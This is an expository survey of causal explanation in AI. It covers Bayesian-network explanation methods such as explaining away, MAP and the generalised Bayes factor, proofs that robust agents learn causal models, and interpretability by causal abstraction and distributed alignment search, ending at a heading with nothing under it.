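Miao (2023), in *Reducing Causality to Functions with Structural Models*, offers an account of causal direction that does not use interventions. Miao proposes that causation consists of mathematical functions from causes to effects. A function gives exactly one output for each input, but it has no inverse if several inputs give the same output, as 2 and −2 do for y = x². Miao takes this to explain the asymmetry of causation, since different causes can lead to the same effect.

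The flagpole example poses a difficulty for this proposal. With the sun fixed at 45 degrees, each height gives a different shadow length, so the function from height to shadow length has an inverse. Yet changing the shadow with a lamp doesn't change the pole's height. A transformer whose inputs are restricted to prompts poses the same difficulty.

Miao requires only that causal functions can fail to be injective, so a defender could look at a wider range of cases, such as those in which the sun moves. This does not favour the true direction, because both the original equation and its reverse are then many-to-one. A 10 m shadow may come from a 10 m pole with the sun at 45 degrees or a 20 m pole with the sun at about 63 degrees, so the shadow's length alone does not determine its causes. Likewise, a 10 m pole may correspond to a 10 m shadow at 45 degrees or a 5 m shadow at about 63 degrees.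 Miao counts two models as semantically equivalent when exactly the same combinations of values satisfy them. The two flagpole models meet that condition, although they disagree about the lamp.

Data can contain evidence of causal direction even when the function has an inverse. Woodward describes a machine-learning method for two variables linked by a one-to-one function with no noise. Suppose that the values of the cause are spread evenly and that the curve relating cause to effect is flat in some places and steep in others. The values of the effect then bunch together where the curve is flat. The inverse curve is steep exactly where these values bunch, so it looks fitted to them. The method treats such a fit as a sign that the direction is wrong. On water levels along the Rhine, where upstream levels cause downstream ones, it gets the direction right about 75 per cent of the time.

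The method assumes that the function is not specially fitted to the distribution of its inputs. This is doubtful for a trained network, because training fits a function to data. But researchers don't need to infer the direction of a network's computation from statistics, because the code fixes the order of the steps.

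## Explaining a conclusion drawn in a Bayesian network

An expert system built on a Bayesian network includes a graph of its domain. A medical system, for example, stores arrows from diseases to symptoms and the associated probabilities, and computes the probability of each disease given a patient's findings. On one view, its conclusions are unusually easy to explain because the arrows match how people already describe the domain.

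Lacave and Díez (2002) argue in *A review of explanation methods for Bayesian networks* that people tend to interpret events as causes and effects, so experts find a causal network easier to build and correct, and users find it easier to understand. They add that a causal network supports certain patterns of inference that a program can recognise and put into words.

However, Lacave and Díez think that the inference itself is harder to explain in a Bayesian network than in a program that imitates human reasoning. MYCIN, an early medical expert system, could explain a conclusion by listing the rules it had applied. The corresponding record for a Bayesian network is a list of multiplications. A doctor may agree with every arrow in the network and still not understand why the probability of a disease went up.

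### An alarm with two causes

Suppose a burglary and an earthquake are independent and each has probability 0.1 on a given night. Either one sets off a house alarm, and nothing else does. The domain graph is burglary → alarm ← earthquake.

The alarm rings if there is a burglary, an earthquake or both, so it rings with probability 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19. Every burglary sets it off, so the probability of a burglary given the alarm is 0.1 / 0.19, or about 0.526. If the owner then hears that there was an earthquake, the probability of a burglary returns to 0.1, because the earthquake alone would have set off the alarm. This is called explaining away. When an effect has several possible causes, confirming one lowers the probability of the others. It happens here because the alarm is a collider in the graph, so knowing that it rang links burglaries and earthquakes, just as storms and strikes are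 linked when the ferry stops.

The inference from alarm to burglary runs against the arrow. The alarm explains why the system computes a high probability of burglary, but not why a burglary occurred, as we would expect if explanations have to follow the arrows. Nothing else in this network explains the burglary either, since burglary has no parents in the graph.

*Defining Explanation in Probabilistic Systems* (Chajewska and Halpern, 2013) illustrates this distinction with an example. Wet grass is a good answer to "why do you believe it rained last night?" but a bad answer to "why did it rain?". Chajewska and Halpern still regard both kinds of explanation as causal, because believing that the grass is wet causes the belief that it rained. *Most Relevant Explanation in Bayesian Networks* (Yuan, Lim and Lu, 2014) uses the same example but argues that some legitimate why-questions don't call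 for a causal explanation. For a computer program, Chajewska and Halpern's position seems easier to defend. Changing the input from "alarm" to "no alarm" lowers the computed probability of a burglary from 0.526 to 0, so the input is a cause of the belief in Woodward's sense.

So there are three things a user might be asking about:

- The cause of a fact, such as why the alarm rang. The arrows of the domain graph represent this.
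- The evidence for a belief. The probabilities in the domain graph determine how strongly each finding supports a conclusion, and the influence can travel along a path in either direction.
- The steps of the algorithm. Only the computation graph represents these.

As with the barometer, the evidence can stay the same when the causal arrows are wrong. A network with arrows from alarm to burglary, from alarm to earthquake and from burglary to earthquake can represent the same joint distribution, but it predicts that ringing the alarm by hand would make a burglary more likely.

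Two programs can also use the same domain graph and reach the same answer by different steps. One might list the four combinations of burglary and earthquake, discard the one in which the alarm stays silent, and rescale the rest. Another might use message passing, Pearl's method in which neighbouring nodes exchange numbers. The burglary node starts with 0.1 for "burglary" and 0.9 for "no burglary". The alarm node sends it the probability of ringing in each case, 1 and 0.1. Multiplying gives 0.1 and 0.09, and rescaling these to sum to 1 gives 0.526 and 0.474. Once the earthquake is known, the probability of ringing is 1 in both cases, so the multiplication leaves 0.1 and 0.9 unchanged.

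### What explanation methods return

Much of the research on explaining Bayesian networks is about finding causes for the observed evidence. The oldest approach, from Pearl's 1988 book on probabilistic reasoning, returns the most probable explanation, which is the assignment of values to all unobserved variables that has the highest probability given the evidence.

After the alarm, "burglary and no earthquake" and "earthquake and no burglary" tie at 0.474, and "both" has probability 0.053. If we raise the earthquake's prior probability from 0.10 to 0.11, the most probable explanation is "earthquake and no burglary", at 0.497. A user who takes this explanation as the system's conclusion would think there was no burglary, even though the network gives a burglary a probability of 0.503.

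A partial version, usually called maximum a posteriori (MAP) assignment, assigns values only to chosen target variables. Its answer can depend on how finely the modeler divides the possibilities. In an example that Yuan and colleagues take from Shimony, Mr Smith is healthy with probability 0.8. If he is healthy he probably goes hiking, and if not he probably stays at home. He survives his holiday, and we want to explain this by his health and where he went. If hiking is a single option, the best explanation is that he was healthy and went hiking, with probability 0.76. If the modeler splits hiking into 100 equally likely trails, each explanation that includes a particular trail has probability below 0.01, and the best explanation becomes that he was unhealthy and stayed at home, at 0.15, even though the probability that he was healthy, given that he survived, is 0.84 in both models.

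Yuan and colleagues propose a method that decides for itself which target variables to mention. It scores an explanation x of evidence e by the generalised Bayes factor:

GBF(x; e) = P(e | x) / P(e | not x)

The score measures how many times more probable the evidence is if the explanation is true than if it is false. The most relevant explanation is the one with the highest score. For the alarm, "burglary" scores 10 and "burglary and no earthquake" scores 9.1, so the method leaves out the earthquake.

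Several methods have been compared on a circuit whose four gates pass current only when defective. Current can flow through gate A, or through B and then either C or D. Someone observes current and wants to know why it is flowing.

| Method | Explanation it returns |
|---|---|
| Most probable single fault | B defective |
| MAP | B and C defective, A and D in order |
| Highest probability of the evidence | all four defective |
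| Most relevant explanation | B and C defective |

The single fault is not enough, because current that passes B still has to get through C or D. MAP adds two facts that don't matter, and the third method lists every gate as defective because the current is almost certain if they all are. The most relevant explanation seems the best of the four. It also handles explaining away, since "A defective" scores 39.44 by itself but only 1.03 once we know that B and C are defective.

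The score measures how much the evidence favours an explanation, not how probable the explanation is. The best explanation, "B and C defective", scores 42.62 but has a prior probability of 0.015, so its probability after the evidence is only about 0.39.

Like Salmon's statistical relevance, the score has no causal direction, so low pressure and the storm each score 9 as an explanation of the other. Yuan and colleagues intend their method for non-causal networks too, and the modeler has to pick sensible target variables.

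Relevance also depends on the purpose of the explanation. *A Taxonomy of Explainable Bayesian Networks* (2021) applies the method to a small textbook network about lung disease and finds that smoking is a probable cause of a patient's shortness of breath but not the most relevant one. That result may suit a doctor choosing a treatment, but a doctor advising on prevention would want to know about the smoking. The listener's knowledge also matters, and Halpern and Pearl make it part of their definition of explanation in *Causes and Explanations*.

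### Tracing arguments through the network

Other methods show how the evidence affects a conclusion. Suermondt's program INSITE, which Lacave and Díez describe, measures how much the probability of a hypothesis changes when it leaves out a finding. It then looks for the paths through the network that carry this influence and marks any that conflict with the overall result. Druzdzel and Henrion's method attaches the sentence "A may cause B" to each step along an arrow and "B is evidence for A" to each step against one.

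In the weather example, this would give the explanation that a low reading is evidence of low pressure, and low pressure may cause a storm. This wording distinguishes evidence from causes, which is an advantage over the methods that only return a list of values. A program that shortens the argument to "the low reading supports a storm" loses this distinction.

Treating findings one at a time can also mislead. The absence of an earthquake does not by itself change the probability of a burglary, but together with the alarm it makes a burglary certain. A method that scores each finding separately would leave out the absence of an earthquake. If two sirens share one detector, leaving out either siren doesn't change the conclusion, so both look irrelevant even though together they are the only evidence. A program can group findings that interact into a single argument, but the number of possible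 groups doubles with every additional finding.

Causal statements in an explanation are only as reliable as the network's arrows. Sevilla (2020), in *Explaining data using causal Bayesian networks*, observes that networks built by hand usually follow their designers' causal intuitions, but networks learned from data may not. A standard learning algorithm can't distinguish Markov equivalent graphs, so the direction of some of its arrows is arbitrary. Sevilla wants programs to show users which arrows the data determine.

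He describes one case in which the data do establish that one variable affects another, under mild assumptions. Suppose a drug is associated with patients' health. Income and insurance are independent, but become dependent among patients with the same drug status. Income is associated with health, but not among patients with the same drug status. Then the drug affects health in every acyclic graph that fits the data, even if there are unmeasured common causes. Roughly, the first pattern shows that the drug is a collider between income and insurance. If a hidden cause produced the link between drug and health, the drug would also be a collider on the path from income to health, and income and health would be dependent among patients with the same drug status.

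The evidence on whether such explanations help people is thin. Chajewska and Halpern cite experiments from 1992 by Suermondt and Cooper in which medical students used diagnosis systems, but they give no effect sizes. The students trusted a system more when it explained its diagnosis. They were also more confident in disagreeing with it when the explanation failed to account for all aspects of the case. The second result is more encouraging, because a persuasive but wrong explanation could also raise trust.

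Lacave and Díez report a 1989 experiment by Elsaesser and Henrion on the phrases people choose to describe a change in probability. The choice depended more on the difference between the two probabilities than on their ratio or the odds ratio. The generalised Bayes factor is an odds ratio, so its ranking of explanations may not match users' sense of how much the evidence has changed a probability. Many of the methods in Lacave and Díez's review had not been implemented, even as prototypes.

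### Systems with no explicit network

Nobody wrote a causal network into most current AI systems, but they may have learned one. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that any agent that copes well with a sufficiently wide range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of it.

The alarm example shows why this is plausible. Suppose a program earns a point for correctly guessing whether there is a burglary. When the alarm rings on an ordinary night, the program should guess "burglary", which has probability 0.526. When the program is told that an engineer is ringing the alarm as a test, it should guess "no burglary", because do(alarm = on) leaves the probability of a burglary at 0.1. A program that had learned only the association between the alarm and burglary would guess "burglary" on test nights too, and be wrong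 nine times in ten.

In the theorem, an agent observes some variables, makes one decision and receives a utility (a numerical score). Its regret is the amount by which its expected utility falls short of the best achievable. The changes are local interventions, which alter a variable by a rule that ignores all other variables, for example by fixing its value or adding a constant. The theorem also allows mixtures, in which chance selects the intervention. It has four main assumptions:

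- The agent's decision has no effect on the environment variables that determine its utility. This holds for classifying images but not for steering a robot.
- No single policy is best whatever the probabilities in the environment are.
- The environment is a causal Bayesian network with finitely many values per variable, and it includes all common causes, though the agent need not observe them.
- The agent's regret is at most δ under every mixture of local interventions on the environment variables, including those that withhold some of its inputs.

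If δ is zero, the agent's policies determine the graph and the probabilities of all the variables that influence its utility, except in a set of environments of measure zero. If δ is small, they determine the probabilities up to an error that grows in proportion to δ, and weak arrows may be missing from the graph. Richens and Everitt also prove a converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to find policies with low regret.

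The proof finds the point at which the agent's decision changes. Suppose that with probability q the engineer only tests the alarm, and otherwise somebody also stages a burglary. The program knows q but not which of the two happened. If x is the probability of a burglary when the alarm is only being tested, the overall probability is qx + (1 − q). An optimal program switches from "burglary" to "no burglary" when this equals 0.5. If we see it switch at q = 0.556, we can solve for x and get 0.1, which is P(burglary | do(alarm = on)). A program that wrongly treated the test as evidence of a burglary would use 0.526 for x and never switch. Richens and Everitt recover each variable's probabilities and direct causes by repeating this with all the other variables held fixed. They also tried the method on simulated agents in 1,000 randomly generated environments with two hidden variables each.

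No real agent is likely to meet the fourth assumption in full. Richens and Everitt expect that agents robust to fewer changes still reveal part of the causal model, and that the first assumption mainly simplifies the proofs. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper that drops the first assumption, *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation*. Richens, Everitt and two co-authors also studied general agents, rather than robust ones, in *General agents contain world models* (2025).

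These theorems concern the domain graph. Richens and Everitt conclude that the agent's policy is "informationally equivalent" to a causal model, meaning that anyone who knows the policy under every change could answer the same causal questions as with the model. The proof uses only the agent's decisions and makes no assumption about how the agent reaches them.

For example, one program could store the alarm network and compute the effect of each change. Another could look up the right guess in an enormous table with an entry for every combination of change and observation. If their guesses always agree, the theorem applies equally to both, and we could use either program to recover the same arrow from burglary to alarm. But the explanation "it worked out that the engineer's test doesn't cause burglaries" would be true of the first program and false of the second. The theorem also covers agents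 that retrain on data from the changed environment, whose causal information may come partly from the new data.

To find out whether a system uses a causal model, we have to change something inside it. Richens and Everitt mention a 2022 experiment that did this to a network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The researchers found a representation of the board in the network's activations. When they altered it, the network's predictions changed to fit the altered board, even for positions unlike any in its training data.

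## The view that a network's reasoning is the algorithm it causally implements

Two programs can make the same guess about a burglary every night and still work differently. One might compute the guess from a stored alarm network, while the other looks it up in a table. On one view of AI explanation, the difference is how each program would respond to changes in its intermediate steps. On this view, to explain a neural network's answers, we look for a simple algorithm whose steps correspond to parts of the network. We must then show that changing a part of the network has the same effect on the output as changing the corresponding step of the algorithm.

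This view builds on Woodward's idea that explaining something means showing what would have happened if things had been different. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) treats computational explanation as causal explanation in which an algorithm supplies the causal model.

### A causal model with nothing hidden

A neural network meets the definition of a structural causal model. Its activations are the variables, and a known function computes each one from activations in earlier layers. A typical unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products, and outputs the total, or zero if the total is negative. These functions contain no noise, and anyone who has the weights can set any activation to any value and compute the effect on later activations.

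Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, point out that a network's weights and functions already give a complete causal account of what it does. The open question is which simpler causal model also describes the network in terms people understand. Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, contrast research on neural networks with research on weather or brains, where nobody has access to the true low-level model.

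A simpler model can explain more than a complete one. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues recall an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, in which a bird has learned to peck at anything red. Saying that the bird pecked because the target was crimson would be misleading, since it would also have pecked at a scarlet one. A list of activations to eight decimal places is misleading in a similar way, because it doesn't separate the differences that affect the answer from those that don't.

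### A circuit that compares relations

The standard example is a task from animal psychology that David Premack introduced in 1983. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to judge whether the relation within the first pair, "same" or "different", also holds within the second. The correct answer is "yes" for two triangles followed by two squares, and also for a triangle and a square followed by a circle and a star. It is "no" for two triangles followed by a circle and a star. Chimpanzees and two-year-old children can do this with some help from explicit symbols. Some researchers argued that the task requires a symbolic architecture and that neural networks would fail to generalise on it.

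An obvious algorithm compares the objects in each pair and then compares the two results. As a causal model, it is a circuit with four inputs and three equality gates:

B₁ = 1 if A₁ = A₂, and 0 otherwise

B₂ = 1 if A₃ = A₄, and 0 otherwise

C = 1 if B₁ = B₂, and 0 otherwise

Geiger, Harding and Icard give a small network that implements this circuit. In a slightly adapted version, each input x is 0 or 1 and the first hidden layer has four units:

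h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁), h₃ = max(0, x₃ − x₄), h₄ = max(0, x₄ − x₃)

The sum d = h₁ + h₂ is 0 if the first two inputs match and 1 if they don't, and e = h₃ + h₄ does the same for the other two. A second hidden layer and an output unit then compute

y = max(0, |d − e| − 0.99(d + e))

If exactly one pair matches, y is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01 and the network outputs "no". Otherwise, y is 0 and the network outputs "yes".

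The circuit and the network give the same answers, but so would many other algorithms. To test whether the network works like the circuit, we can use an interchange intervention, in which we run a network on one input (the base) while setting some of its activations to the values they take on another (the source). Suppose we think that h₃ and h₄ together correspond to B₂. We then run both the circuit and the network on the base, with B₂ in the circuit and h₃ and h₄ in the network set to their source values, and compare the outputs.

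| Run | Inputs | B₁, B₂ | Circuit's answer | h₁, h₂, h₃, h₄ | y | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1, 0 | no | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0.01 | no |
| Source | 1, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1 | no | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.01 | no |
| Base, with the second comparison from the source | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1 | yes | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | yes |

Neither input produces a "yes" by itself. If the circuit is right, combining the base input's first comparison with the source input's second should produce one, and it does.

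This is informative because a different algorithm could also solve the task perfectly. It would compare the first two objects and store the result, but never use it, and work out the answer directly from all four inputs. Changing its stored comparison would have no effect on its answer. But when we transfer h₁ and h₂ from the source to the base, the network's answer changes from "no" to "yes", so h₁ and h₂ are not an unused record of the first comparison.

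### What it takes for the circuit to be an abstraction

Causal abstraction is the general relation in which a simple causal model predicts, through a translation of states, how a detailed one responds to interventions. Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern defined a strict version, constructive abstraction, in 2019. Each variable of the simple model gets its own group of low-level variables, and no two groups overlap. A function then translates the values in a group into a value of the simple variable. The simple model H is a constructive abstraction of the detailed model L if

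τ(L after intervention i) = H after intervention ω(i)

for every intervention i on whole groups that the translation covers. Here τ translates states and ω translates interventions. We must get the same result whether we intervene on the network and translate the outcome, or translate the intervention and carry it out on the algorithm.

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues show that every translation of this kind consists of three operations, and the example uses all three. We ignore some variables (the second hidden layer), group others (h₁ with h₂, and h₃ with h₄), and merge values whose differences don't matter. The pair h₁, h₂ is (1, 0) when the first input is larger and (0, 1) when the second is larger, and both translate to "different".

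The small network has 16 possible inputs, so there are 256 ways to choose a base and a source when transferring one comparison, and 4,096 ways to choose a base and two sources when transferring both. The circuit predicts the outcome of all of them. Large networks have too many combinations to test, and the match is rarely perfect, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the proportion of interchange interventions after which the network's output agrees with the algorithm's. If the base and the source were always the same input, the transfers would change nothing, and the score would only measure how often the network and the algorithm give the same answer.

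Rerunning a network in this way also removes an obstacle to measuring natural direct and indirect effects. No single experiment on the ship's captain could combine his decision under one pressure with the barometer reading from another. An interchange intervention makes the equivalent combination in a network by running the base input with an intermediate activation from the source input, which lets us measure the indirect effect through that activation.

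Lorenz and Tull propose a stricter relation, in which each mechanism has to match as well as the results of interventions. In the example, the first equality gate would have to correspond to the weights from x₁ and x₂ to h₁ and h₂. Lorenz and Tull leave open how often the usual abstractions meet this condition.

### Turning the axes

Unlike the hand-built network, trained networks tend to spread a piece of information over many units and use each unit for several purposes, so no group of units corresponds to a single step.

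Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate the problem with a network that computes "and". It should output "yes" only if both of its inputs are 1. Its two hidden units hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees:

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The output is "yes" if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1.8, which happens only for the input (1, 1).

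If the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1), an algorithm that takes its first input from the source and its second from the base has two 1s, so it outputs "yes". If we assume h₁ stands for the first input and copy its value from the source, the hidden units become 0.60 and 0.94. They sum to 1.54 and the network outputs "no", so judged by its individual units, the network doesn't implement the algorithm.

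However, we can rotate the hidden values back by 20 degrees before the transfer. The base becomes (0, 1) and the source (1, 1). Taking the first coordinate from the source gives (1, 1), and rotating forward again gives hidden values of 0.60 and 1.28. These sum to 1.88, so the network outputs "yes", as the algorithm predicts. The rotation changes only the coordinates we use to describe the network's activations.

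This leads to a broader definition. An algorithm is an abstraction of a network after a change of variables if we can redescribe the network's state, without losing information, so that the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the redescribed network. Geiger, Harding and Icard propose that this is what it means for a network to implement an algorithm.

Whether a network counts as implementing an algorithm then depends largely on which changes of variables we allow. Even the rival algorithm that never uses its stored comparison implements the circuit under a suitable redescription. Its answer shows whether the two comparisons agree, so we can always recover the second comparison from the answer and the first. But setting B₁ in this description means fixing the stored comparison and rewriting the function that computes the answer. Probably no one would call that finding a step in the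 rival's reasoning. If we allow every redescription, nearly any network implements any algorithm that solves its task.

In practice, most researchers allow only rotations and similar linear changes. Geiger, Harding and Icard know of no pretrained large language model in which a causal variable has been found to need a non-linear description, although there are examples in small recurrent networks. The lack of examples in large models may partly reflect researchers' methods, most of which assume linearity.

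### Searching for the rotation

In the "and" network we knew the angle. For a trained network, Geiger, Wu and colleagues find the rotation with a method they call distributed alignment search:

1. Write down a candidate algorithm, and choose a layer of the network and a number of coordinates for each variable of the algorithm.
2. Start with some rotation R of that layer's activations.
3. Run the network on a base and a source, and rotate both sets of activations.
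4. Replace the base's values with the source's in the coordinates assigned to the variable, rotate back, and let the network finish its run.
5. Carry out the corresponding intervention on the algorithm, and measure how far the network's output is from the algorithm's.
6. Adjust R by gradient descent to reduce this difference, and repeat with other pairs of inputs. The network's own weights stay fixed.

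If h is the list of activations in the chosen layer, steps 3 and 4 replace the base's activations with

h* = R⁻¹[(1 − m) ∘ R h(base) + m ∘ R h(source)]

where m has a 1 for each coordinate assigned to the variable and a 0 elsewhere, and ∘ multiplies two lists entry by entry.

They trained a network with three hidden layers on the same-relation task, using random vectors as objects, and it also solved the task for vectors it had not seen in training. When each of the two comparisons was assigned eight coordinates of a 16-unit layer, the search reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 1.00 in the first hidden layer. A brute-force search over groups of individual units reached only 0.60, and the grouping closest to the learned rotation reached 0.73. In the third layer, every method scored about 0.5, the chance level, perhaps because the network had already combined the two comparisons.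 The scores are the best of three runs and were measured on the same data used to fit the rotation.

A perfect score can still mislead about what a variable represents. Geiger, Wu and colleagues also studied BERT, an older language model, after training it to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs by a single word. For example, "a man is talking to someone in a taxi" implies "a man is talking to someone in a car". The candidate algorithm works out whether the differing word in the first sentence entails the one in the second, and reverses the result if the sentence contains a negation. This algorithm also scored 1.00, in BERT's ninth layer.

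But a second rotation split the coordinates for "the first word entails the second" into parts that represented the words themselves, with an accuracy of up to 0.98. The network seems to have stored the two words, and transferring both from one run to another also transfers the relation between them. When the researchers tried the same split on the first comparison in the same-relation network, the score was about 0.51. That network therefore does appear to have computed "same" or "different" and discarded the objects.

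### A language model checks a price

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, applied a version of the search to Alpaca, a language model with seven billion parameters. They prompted it to say yes only if an item cost between two given prices, and it was right 85 per cent of the time. They compared four algorithms that would each solve the task perfectly. Their version of the search also learned how many coordinates each variable needed, which was between 5 and 10 per cent of the total.

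| Algorithm | Variable transferred between runs | Best accuracy found | Accuracy with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower limit | whether the amount is above the lower price | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| Both limits | whether it is above the lower price; whether it is below the upper price | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| Midpoint | the price halfway between the limits | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| Whole bracket | the two limits as a single unit | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

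Suppose the limits are 3.00 and 8.00 dollars. 9.50 passes the lower check but fails the upper one, and 2.00 fails the lower check but passes the upper one, so the correct answer is "no" for both. If we run the model on 9.50 and replace the result of its upper check with the result from the run on 2.00, the algorithm with both limits predicts "yes". Alpaca's responses to interventions of this kind fitted the two limit-checking algorithms much better than the other two. The results of the checks were clearest about a third of the way through the layers, just after the amount in the prompt, and the model later copied them to the final position, where it produces the answer.

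The researchers then tested whether the rotation still worked under new conditions. This matters because a flexible search can find apparent structure even in an untrained network. A rotation learned with limits of 5.49 and 8.49 scored 0.95 with limits of 2.51 and 5.51. Accuracy was 0.83 when irrelevant text preceded the instruction, and also 0.83 when the model had to answer "True" or "False" instead of "Yes" or "No".

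With an accuracy of 0.86, the algorithm with both limits still predicts the result of about one intervention in seven wrongly. Alpaca's mistakes account for only part of this, because the score rose only to 0.88 on inputs the model answered correctly. Wu and colleagues also point out that even a perfect score would not show that the algorithm is the only correct one, and that a low score may mean only that the search failed or that nobody thought of the right algorithm.

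### Benchmarks and new inputs

Both 2023 studies used models that are small by current standards and started from tasks with an obvious solution. Since then, researchers have tried to compare methods on common tests. *MIB* (2025) introduces one such test, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. Its results confirm the value of attribution methods, which estimate how much each part of a network contributes to an output. The results also cast doubt on how useful the features learned by sparse autoencoders are for locating causal variables that researchers already know about. Sparse autoencoders are auxiliary networks that rewrite activations as a combination of a few features from a large collection, and they learn those features without guidance from a candidate algorithm.

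Another test is whether locating the variables helps predict how the model will behave on new kinds of input. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tried to predict when a language model's answers to such inputs would be correct. In the price task, for example, the new inputs might give the amount in Turkish lira. One of their methods checks whether the algorithm's key variables are present when the model processes the new input, and the other predicts from the values of those variables.

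On tasks that included manipulating symbols, recalling facts and following instructions, both methods were good at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones when the kind of input was familiar. On unfamiliar kinds, they did better than methods that used features of the activations without considering their causal role. These results are better evidence for the view than a high interchange score, because the researchers who fit a rotation also choose the inputs they score it on.

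### A graph for one prompt

Distributed alignment search can only test an algorithm that someone has already proposed. The other main method, building an attribution graph, starts with a single prompt and no proposed algorithm. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, used this method on Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025).

The researchers first train a substitute for the parts of each layer that process one token position at a time. The substitute uses many features, only a few of which are active at once. Many of the features have a recognisable meaning, such as "Texas". For a given prompt, the researchers freeze the attention patterns, which control how information moves between token positions, at their values in the original model. They also add error terms wherever the substitute's results differ from the original's.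 With these parts fixed, each feature affects later ones in proportion to how active it is, so a program can calculate the strength of every arrow and delete the weak ones. The researchers then group related features by hand.

In one example, the model is prompted for the capital of the state containing Dallas and outputs "Austin". In the graph, arrows lead from "Dallas" to "Texas", and from "Texas" and "capital" to "Austin". A weaker route leads directly from "Dallas" to "Austin". If "Texas" is an intermediate step, replacing it with another state should change the output to that state's capital. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated California features instead, and the model output "Sacramento".

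They report, based on their own judgment rather than a score, that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are among these successes. Even a successful graph omits some of the causes. Because the attention patterns are frozen, the graph can't show why the model attended to one word rather than another, and its error terms stand for computation that nobody has interpreted. The graph also describes only a single run, whereas the price-checking algorithm makes predictions about every pair of limits and every amount.

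### Answers and control in familiar terms

Suppose Alpaca says "no" to 9.50 dollars when the limits are 3.00 and 8.00, and somebody asks why. With the weights, we could calculate what would have happened after any change to any activation, but we wouldn't know which changes to test. If Alpaca implements the algorithm that checks both limits, the amount passed the lower check and failed the upper one. A lower limit of 1.00 would have made no difference, and an upper limit of 9.80 would have changed the answer to "yes". We can also produce a "yes" without changing the prompt, by overwriting the coordinates that hold the result of the upper check.

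The strongest case for the view is that an algorithm that passes these tests lets us answer what-if questions and control the outcome, in terms such as "above the lower limit". The interventions are also modular, so we can change the result of one check without changing the other. Geiger, Harding and Icard compare such an algorithm to a map of the ways one can control the network. They find it hard to imagine what more a causal explanation could provide to someone who wants to understand one network's behaviour on a fixed set of inputs.

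Most people also want to know what happens with other inputs. If a child passes the same-relation test with shapes and faces because she uses the circuit, she should also pass it with arrows that point up or down, as long as she can tell them apart. A network should too, but only if it feeds the new objects into the same two comparisons. Geiger, Harding and Icard think this is likely when the variables match the way the network itself encodes information, and unlikely when they exist only under a contrived redescription. They therefore accept that an algorithm may not explain very much about a network that implements it.

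## The view that agreement under intervention is not enough

Some researchers think that an algorithm can pass every intervention test that anyone runs and still describe steps the network does not take.

### Two barometers that always agree

Suppose a small network receives readings x₁ and x₂ from two barometers, where 1 means "low" and 0 means "normal". The barometers hang side by side and always give the same reading. The network copies the readings into two hidden units, h₁ = x₁ and h₂ = x₂, and forecasts a storm whenever h₁ is 1. It never uses h₂.

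Suppose somebody proposes that the network bases its forecast on the second barometer. The proposal fails when we test individual units, because copying h₂ from another run leaves the forecast unchanged. But we can also describe the hidden layer with two new coordinates, u = h₂ and v = h₁ − h₂, without losing information, since h₁ = u + v. The coordinate u is exactly the second barometer's reading, and v is always 0.

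Suppose both readings are normal in the base and low in the source. We replace u with its source value of 1, leave v at 0, and translate back to get h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 1. The network forecasts a storm, as the proposal predicts. The proposal's predictions are correct for all four possible pairs of base and source.

An alignment map is a function that translates a network's activations into the variables of a proposed algorithm. In this example, the map carries information from h₂ to h₁, although the network has no such connection. An input on which the barometers disagreed would expose the mistake, because the network would follow the first barometer, but the data contain no such input.

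### Any algorithm, any network

The barometer map is linear and very simple. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens with no restriction on the alignment map, except that it must work one layer at a time and lose no information. They prove that any network that solves a task then matches any algorithm that solves it. The match covers the interventions that researchers run in practice, which only set variables to values that some input, or some other intervention of this kind, can produce. The theorem has five assumptions:

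- One could number the possible inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on. This holds for text and for digital images.
- Different inputs give different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible answer has some setting of the activations that produces it.
- The network is wide and deep enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own coordinate, in the right order, with at least one coordinate to spare in each layer.
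- The network solves the task.

The second assumption is injectivity, which transformers almost always have. The third can fail if a model's last layer is too narrow for its vocabulary, so that some words can never be its top prediction, but this seems rare in practice.

The idea of the proof is easiest to see in a layer with two coordinates, one for a variable of the algorithm and one spare. We choose a map that sends the activations for input 3 to (3, 3) and those for input 7 to (7, 7). Each coordinate now identifies the whole input, so we can use it to compute the value of any variable in any algorithm.

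If input 3 is the base and input 7 the source, transferring the first coordinate gives (7, 3), which no input produces by itself. We can therefore choose which activations (7, 3) translates back to, and we pick some that make the network give the answer the algorithm predicts. The third assumption guarantees that such activations exist. The proof does this for every combination, layer by layer. There are always unused activations left, because there are only countably many combinations and uncountably many suitable activations.

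The map in this proof is a lookup table of the algorithm's answers, and the network contributes only the final part of the computation, from activations to output. Sutter and colleagues call this "a form of extreme overfitting". Hilary Putnam raised a similar problem in philosophy in 1988, when he argued that under a loose enough definition of implementation, every ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton.

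### A perfect score for an untrained model

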